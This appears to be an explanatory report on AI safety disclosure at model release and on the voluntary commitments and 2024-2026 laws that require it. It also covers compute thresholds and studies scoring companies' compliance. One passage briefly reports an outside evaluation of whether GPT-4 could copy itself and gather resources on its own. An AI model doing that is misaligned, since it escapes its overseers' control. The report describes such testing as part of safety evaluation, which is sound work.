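# Publishing AI model safety information at release: the transparency obligations of 2024 and 2025

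## What developers publish when they release a model, and who has pressed them to

When an AI company releases a new model, whether through an app, a paid API or a public download, it usually publishes documents describing what the model is for, how the company tested it and what dangers it found. For years, each company decided for itself whether to publish such documents and what to include. In 2023 and 2024, governments began collecting promises from companies about this practice. The law has required parts of it in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026.

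Companies commonly publish five kinds of document, though they use the names loosely. A model card is a short public description of a model, its intended uses, its limits and its test results. A system card is longer and describes the safety testing and safeguards in detail. A technical report resembles a research paper and mostly covers performance on exams and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A safety framework is a standing document in which a company explains how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. A training data summary outlines the text, images and other material the model learned from. "Safety report" is a general term for any public document that accompanies a model and describes its safety testing, whatever its title.

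### From model cards to system cards

The model card grew out of research on biased image software. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her colleagues later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that such faults were discovered only after companies had started using the models, because the documentation gave buyers almost no useful information. The group, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model carry a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may change performance (such as skin type or the camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats.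 The most important section is the quantitative results, which the developer breaks down by group and by combination of groups so that readers can see where the model performs poorly for some people even if its average score is good.

Mitchell and colleagues made two concessions to companies, and developers still rely on both. A developer that cannot describe its training data may give only minimal information about it, and no developer has to reveal proprietary training techniques.

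A smile detector, one of the paper's two worked examples, does a single job, but much commercial AI is more complex. In February 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, proposed a document for the whole product. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) called it a system card, intended to show a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image classifier may help to flag harmful posts in one product and pick recommendations in another, and that a card for the classifier alone covers neither use. The pilot card explained to Instagram users how the app ranks their feed.

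OpenAI gave the term "system card" its present meaning in March 2023, when it attached one to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI credited both earlier formats in a footnote, but its card focused on the model's dangers. More than 50 outside experts, from fields that included chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, tried to make the model behave harmfully. OpenAI compared an early version that had few safeguards with the version it launched, and listed twelve areas of risk, ranging from made-up facts to weapons. A separate organisation, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, that it had hand-picked the examples, and that the exercise was not a complete evaluation.

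*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now issue such documents with their model releases. The paper adds that an outsider with access to a model can check the documents' statements about what it refuses to do by asking it to do those things. Statements about the model's training, its internal parts or averaged test results are harder to check from outside, so readers often have to take the developer's word for them.

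### Who reads them, and what for

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for seven kinds of reader, including people who are affected by a model's output and might use a card to seek redress. Three kinds of reader matter in the laws that followed: the public, regulators and downstream providers, which are companies that build their own products on another company's model.

The public, including users, journalists and independent researchers, wants to know whether to rely on a model and whether the company's account of its safety is accurate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a study of the question in September 2024, the month he vetoed a strict AI safety bill. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a state can rely on the industry's knowledge if companies publish enough for others to check, an approach they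 summed up as "trust but verify". They found too little public information on how companies acquire data, what they do for safety and security, how they test models before release and what effects the models have afterwards.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, send a separate Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They do so because a regulator needs to learn of a dangerous model early enough to act, and because companies can show it material that would be unwise to publish, such as the details of a successful attack on the safeguards.

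A downstream provider is responsible to its own customers for what a model does, but hasn't seen how the developer made it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticizes model cards for describing the model by itself, when downstream providers have to manage its risks inside a larger system. Providers have a greater need for information about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a template that covers whether the developer tuned the model for safety, whether the feedback for that tuning came from people or from another AI model, who attacked the model in testing, and whether the testing stopped at release. Lawyers have begun to give buyers similar advice. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam suggests that businesses check their contracts with AI developers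 for safety and reporting terms.

### Why a developer may hold back

Rivals also read these documents. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training data, citing both competition and safety. Competition was still a concern in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that figures on the company's training progress give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki published the figures anyway, saying that shared safety measures were more urgent.

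Meta warned in 2022 that too much detail in a system card could also help attackers reverse-engineer the system. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a public training data summary helps copyright holders find out whether a company used their work and exercise their rights. That gives a company unsure of its sources a good reason not to write one.

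Large developers also seem to gain little from disclosing more. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, and found them most secretive about training data, training compute and what happens to their models in use. Five of the largest, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such firms want to avoid the lowest scores but gain little from the highest. This is a guess from the pattern of scores, though the results at the top are consistent with it. IBM came first with 95, and companies that sell mainly to businesses consistently did well, presumably because their customers ask for this information.

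### Who has pressed for publication

Governments acted first. They obtained promises from companies at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. Legislators followed with statutes: the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. Civil society groups worked on the EU's code and the American bills at the same time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of these groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, also grade the companies publicly. In 2025, Anthropic offered legislators a Frontier Model Transparency Framework, asking them to impose a legal duty on itself and its largest rivals.

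A company that already publishes this information probably asks for such a law because it loses little when its competitors have to do the same. CSIS found that the bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. It also found that Anthropic's proposal was the only one of the nine that left out measures to protect a model from theft. Industry's support has probably made these laws milder and easier to pass.

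Federal pressure on developers reversed in January 2025, when President Trump repealed Biden's order. That December he signed another order, directing the attorney general to form a task force whose sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration softened its position somewhat in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. An order of 2 June, summarised in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), led to a scheme for showing models to the government before release, but CSIS stresses that the scheme is voluntary. In September the heads of six AI companies joined a White House accord on self-regulation and outside audits, which is also non-binding, according to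 CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to legislate, with a law modelled on those of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Whether Congress should override such laws is still in dispute. At a debate on 1 December 2026, a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should set the rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

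Europe's timetable ran more smoothly. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties staggered over the following years. The duties for general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products, began on 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice had appeared only three weeks earlier, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

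### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Legislators wanted the heaviest duties to fall on the most capable models, and to find those models most of them chose training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a sense of scale. One Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so in a week of 604,800 seconds it gets through

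312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

At that rate, a developer needs about 10,000 such chips running at full capacity for a year to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the US state laws. A tenth of that computation reaches 10^25, the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Both thresholds count total operations; CSIS mistakenly spells out FLOPs as operations per second.

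Heim and Koessler explain why training compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can easily estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips can confirm the amount without learning any trade secrets. A developer that trains with less compute to stay under the threshold generally gets a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small firms. Direct tests of capability track risk better, but developers can't run them before the model is trained.

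The two proposed compute only as a first filter, after which regulators should look at the model itself. They named two weaknesses in the measure: better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute, and post-training, the further tuning after the main run, can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. They still advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because the tuning usually used only about 1% as many operations. The AI Act's preamble, by contrast, counts both.

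The compute threshold has since become a less reliable way to identify the most capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Estimates for OpenAI's models also suggest that the threshold covers GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. On an index of general capability, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to figures that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* takes from Kaplan's article. Yet GPT-4.5 is one of only three models that the research group Epoch AI placed above 10^26 as of May 2026, by CSIS's account, and o3 is not among them. Bommasani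 and colleagues, who call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, recommend that governments keep the power to change both what the threshold measures and where it is set.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

"Adopted" means that a law's main duties had not yet started on the date given, and "in force" means that the rules or powers had taken effect.

| Date | Step | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
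| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make safety commitments to the White House | Voluntary | White House announcement |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | In force until January 2025 | Heim and Koessler |
| May 2024 | AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | CSIS |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act becomes law, with duties to start in stages | Adopted | National Law Review |
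| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | Proposed, then vetoed | CSIS |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Repealed | Bommasani and colleagues |
| Mid-2025 | Anthropic offers legislators its transparency framework | Proposed | CSIS |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU publishes the Code of Practice | Voluntary | Arab48 |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties begin for general-purpose AI models | In force | Arab48 |
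| September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs California's SB 53 | Adopted | CSIS |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | In force | Broadband Breakfast |
| December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, to take effect in January 2027 | Adopted | CSIS; Tam |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | In force | Tam |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes a framework for a single national standard | Proposed | Broadband Breakfast |
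| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409; companies may give the government early access to models | Voluntary | Slaughter and May; CSIS |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal rules can displace state AI laws | Proposed | Broadband Breakfast |
| 6 July 2026 | Governor Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Adopted | Dougherty; Tam |
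| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models | In force | Arab48 |
| September 2026 | Six AI companies join the White House accord | Voluntary | CBS News |
| December 2026 | The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, awaits the next Congress | Proposed | Broadband Breakfast |

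## Checking what a developer has promised voluntarily

Developers face no legal penalty for breaking the promises they made to governments in 2023 and 2024, but the promises are public and are the same wherever a company does business. To check a release against them, a reader has to establish whether the company made the promise, in which version, whether that version covers the model, and what the company agreed to publish. The reader can then check whether each promised item appears in a public document.

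The July 2023 commitments are on the archived Biden White House website, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* also contains a copy. The official text of the Seoul commitments is on the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The government added more companies to that page in February 2025.

Some companies keep their own lists of promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recommend a page on which Anthropic lists each of its promises beside the action it believes fulfils it. Such a page shows what the company thinks it has promised, but the company's claims to have kept those promises need separate checking. Meta, for instance, counted its public model documentation as sharing information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for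 this because they read the commitment as covering information beyond what is already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults, without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments range from protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to fighting climate change. The sixth is to publish reports on models. Under the first, those reports will also disclose the company's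 safety procedures and its red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults).

The original text of the promise, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the promise covers practically every flagship model since, or the day a model is released, in which case it excludes any new model less powerful than a rival's.

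The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), uses a different threshold: "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This is easier to apply because it requires comparing a new model only with the same company's previous best. It covers the flagships of weaker companies but not the smaller, cheaper models that developers often release beside a flagship. The September text doesn't state whether it replaces the earlier one for the first seven signatories, so it is prudent to check their models against both.

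For a model within scope, the sixth commitment calls for a report on "all new significant model public releases" but doesn't define "significant". The report has to include tests for dangerous capabilities only to the extent that they are "responsible to publicly disclose", and the company decides what that extent is. The commitment sets no deadline, so a report published weeks after the model doesn't clearly break it. It is also debatable whether a launch counts as a "public release" when the company calls it a preview or an experiment, as in the 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

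To make this text testable, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and kept as close to the original wording as they could. Seven of the questions concern public reporting. The last column below shows how many of the 16 companies passed each one, counted from the paper's individual scores.

| What the company promised to report | A release passes if the company | Passed, of 16 |
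|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | describes what the model can do, for example with benchmark results | 16 |
| Limitations | names weaknesses of this model, beyond those of AI in general | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | names the uses it intends | 12 |
| Inappropriate uses | names the uses it forbids or advises against | 15 |
| Safety evaluations | describes its safety tests, including any for dangerous capabilities | 5 |
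| Societal risks | discusses this model's effects on matters such as bias and fairness | 7 |
| Adversarial testing | gives the results of its attempts to make the model misbehave | 5 |

A developer's score can depend on the exact wording of its promise. Amazon said it had used human, automated, internal and external red-teaming on its Nova models but did not report the results. It got no point for adversarial testing because the companies had promised to report results.

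### How well 16 companies kept their word

The team scored 16 companies on 30 questions each, for a total of 480 scores. For each score, two members independently gave a 1 or a 0, using only evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. The two scorers agreed in 363 cases, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

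Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. On public reporting alone, the average was 64%, with Anthropic at 100% and Apple at 14%. OpenAI scored 71% on public reporting because the team found no account of its flagship model's limitations or intended uses.

The 64% makes the industry look somewhat better than it is. Every company described its model's capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the product, and nearly all listed the uses they forbid. Fewer companies reported the two items that a regulator or a worried customer would presumably care about most. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations, and only five gave results of adversarial testing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI did both.

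Scores on the other commitments need more caution, since public reporting was the only one of the eight under which companies had promised to publish their evidence. A company that guards its model weights very well can still get zero for security if it doesn't discuss its defences publicly, and Wang and colleagues accept that describing them in full could weaken them. They give the average security score as 17% in the abstract but 23% in the table of results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir's score, which is 0% in the introduction and 100% in the table. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

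Companies scored an average of 92% on watermarking, the labelling of AI-made sound and images, largely because those that make no such material got full marks by default. Someone checking a single release would do better to mark an irrelevant promise "not applicable" than to count it as kept.

When a developer has promised to report publicly, a missing document comes much closer to a broken promise, because the document is what was promised. The promise still covers only models within its scope. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, but a July signatory's flagship could be less capable than the industry's best and so, on one reading of the text, need no report.

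The scores also do not show that signing changed any company's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. They suggest testing this by having companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway.

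### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Several had made no commitment at the White House, including Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. The list later grew to 20. The promises cover only "frontier AI", defined in the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose model trails the leaders can therefore again argue that the promises don't apply to it.

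The core promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The numbered clauses set out what the framework and the company's later conduct should contain. The ones that matter most at a release are these:

| Clause | Operative words | Vague words | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | "severe" | Is there a framework, and was it public by the deadline? |
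| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training" | "as appropriate" | Does the company describe a risk assessment of this model that it finished before release? |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | "intolerable" | Does the framework name a threshold, and does the company report how close this model came? |
| IV | In the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | "in the extreme" | If the model crossed a threshold, what did the company do before releasing it? |
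| VII | "Provide public transparency" on clauses I to VI | "disproportionate to the societal benefit" | Is there a public account of each step, or a reason for leaving it out? |
| VIII | Explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part | "if at all" | Does the company name its outside testers, or admit that it had none? |

A company promises to do the assessment in clause I and to tell the public about it in clause VII. Clause VII lets the company withhold anything that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The company makes that judgment itself, and nobody can overrule it. It should still give the fuller version to "trusted actors" such as its home government, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers what a developer should disclose about an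 unfinished model and to whom, which the two clauses leave open.

Clause VIII is weaker than it looks, because a developer that lets no outsiders test its model still keeps the promise if it says so. Checking compliance means looking for that explanation, and a developer fails if its report doesn't mention outside testing.

In the same document, the companies affirm that they will follow current best practice, including publicly reporting capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. This nearly repeats the heading of the sixth White House commitment, so the first four questions in the White House table also apply to xAI and Mistral, for models that count as frontier AI.

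Many signatories missed the deadline for a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The grades are one group's opinions, based mostly on the policies as written, and are less informative about what the companies do.

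It is easier to check who has published anything at all. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, links to frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, it lists no framework from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reaches the same total, counting eight signatories that had not kept the promise.

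A published framework may be too vague to violate clearly. In February 2025 Meta promised to protect its models from theft only to the extent "commercially practicable", and Google warned that it might adopt its own protocols only if other companies adopted similar ones. It is hard to imagine a release that would clearly violate either commitment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and reached a similar conclusion. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a new field, but they found the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

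The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) more recently graded companies' safety frameworks, one of its six subjects. Among the Seoul signatories it covers, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) a D− and Mistral an F. The institute uses its own criteria, so these grades can't show whether a company has improved on its Midas grade.

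### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under the Hiroshima AI Process. The third of its 11 commitments calls for public reports with "meaningful information" on every significant new release, though "meaningful" is a vague term. As Wang and colleagues point out, companies have not signed the code as they did the White House text, so a check should start with whether the company has said it follows the code. Anthropic's list of its commitments includes such a statement.

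In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework to go with the code. Companies volunteer to fill in a questionnaire on how they identify risks, test their systems and inform the public, and the OECD publishes their answers. This gives companies a regular place to explain what they have done, which the White House commitments lacked. But the answers are companies' own accounts of their general practices, so they can't show that a particular model passed its tests. When a model is released, the answers provide further statements to check. For example, if a company has told the OECD that outside experts test its models before launch, its next safety report ought to mention them.

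### The case for voluntary promises, and the reply

Voluntary promises can be made and changed quickly. The White House had its first signatures two years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and it rewrote the definition of a covered model within two months, which no legislature could easily do. Voluntary promises also let companies try different methods while nobody yet knows which tests work best, and Wang and colleagues add that a company can then aim at something other than minimizing its legal risk. A company can also make the same promise in Washington, London and Seoul, whatever the legal system.

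The Seoul summit is the best example of both that reach and its limits. The organisers approached several Chinese companies beforehand, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but only Zhipu signed at the time. 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, and by November 2025 none of the three had published a framework.

Promises can also serve as drafts for legislation. CSIS found that all nine sets of rules it compared, including the Seoul commitments, contain duties to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. Some voluntary practices have spread without any law. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a US government institute test their models. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements for testing before release.

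Critics reply that nothing happens to a company that breaks its promise, and that usually nobody checks. According to Wang and colleagues, a company can avoid being held to commitments by declining to take part, carrying out only some of what it promised, or claiming to have done all of it in terms that nobody can verify. Meanwhile, it enjoys the reputation of having promised. People who welcomed the commitments saw these weaknesses from the start. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the White House promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. At Seoul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the new commitments.

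The evidence on public reporting favours the reply. Companies kept the easy parts of the promise and mostly neglected the parts that might embarrass them, and this was the only commitment outsiders could check. Voluntary promises seem to work best for developers that were inclined to publish anyway.

### Which promises still stand in late 2026

The companies meant the White House commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order did not cancel them, as Wang and colleagues note. Whether newer laws have ended them is debatable, because the text doesn't specify whose regulations count or how much they must cover. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, while the commitments also cover bias and watermarking. An American signatory would find it hard to justify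 treating its promise as expired, at least on those two subjects. The Hiroshima code has no signatures to withdraw, and a company that has publicly adopted it remains answerable for having done so.

The Seoul commitments have no end date, but some of the companies that made them have retreated from earlier safety pledges. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Such a change can greatly weaken clause IV, because it relies on thresholds and procedures that each company sets for itself.

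The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. A release in late 2026 therefore needs checking against both the developer's safety framework in force on the day of release and the version before it. If the company dropped a pledge between the two versions without explaining why, it has broken a promise, even if the new model meets every requirement of the current version.

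## Working out which laws apply to a model

A developer's legal duties depend mostly on facts it can look up: where it offers the model, how much compute it used for training, how large the company is, when it released the model, whether the model's licence is open, and whether the model builds on another company's. The first two facts are enough to exclude most models from these laws.

| Law | Models covered | Heavier duties | Start date |
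|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, usually above 10^23 operations | Models with systemic risk: presumed above 10^25, or designated by the Commission | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | The same | 1 January 2027 |
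| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | The same | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

### Where the developer offers the model

The AI Act covers any company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges and wherever it is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as on the market if it is offered through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains it. It also counts a company's internal use of its own model if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU, so a company can have duties under the Act for a model it has never released.

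A developer can be subject to EU rules even if it doesn't sell its model in the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if another firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the original developer counts as the provider unless it has explicitly excluded EU use. If it has excluded EU use, the firm selling the product takes on the provider's duties.

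In the three US states, a developer must publish when it "deploys" a model, that is, makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving an outside laboratory access mainly to test the model does not count as deployment. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. California's statute has neither provision. New York's geographic limit will exempt few commercial developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers release their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

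### How much compute trained it

For a language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects the error. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, the formula should count only the parameters in use.

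The lowest EU threshold, 10^23 operations, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more operations than this and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The Commission chose the figure as typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the formula, such a model reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

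The Commission allows exceptions on both sides of its threshold of 10^23 operations. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 operations, while a model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 in its consultation, but raised it after deciding that the Act should not cover the kind of smaller models it had used as examples, which academics and nonprofits had built for research.

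The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins, and to give the figure to two significant digits. A developer may argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk, because in its view the model still poses a risk that the developer has to keep managing.

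A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations can still be classed as a systemic risk. The Commission may designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

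The US state threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies it to the combined total for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold by itself. New York and Illinois count operations the same way.

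### How large the developer is

The EU thresholds apply regardless of a developer's size, but under the US state laws size determines how many obligations a developer has. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory owned by a large technology company includes its parent's revenue. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but sold little would not count as large.

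Summaries of these laws often blur the distinction. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) correctly explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but then lists assessments of catastrophic risk among the things "transparency reports must also include". Only large developers owe those assessments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* separates the two groups more clearly. Under California's statute, the duties divide as follows:

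| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | Every frontier developer |
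| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Large frontier developers |

The civil penalties in SB 53 also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under SB 53. New York and Illinois likewise limit their penalties for missing reports to large developers.

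### When the developer released it

The EU rules eventually apply to old models as well as new ones. A developer that put a general-purpose model on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 had to provide its documents from the start, while one that released a model there earlier has until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine both groups of developers since 2 August 2026, but only for breaching duties that already apply to them.

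California requires a transparency report before or at deployment, so a model already on sale when 2026 began needs no report until its developer substantially modifies it. The same will apply in New York and Illinois to models on sale before 2027.

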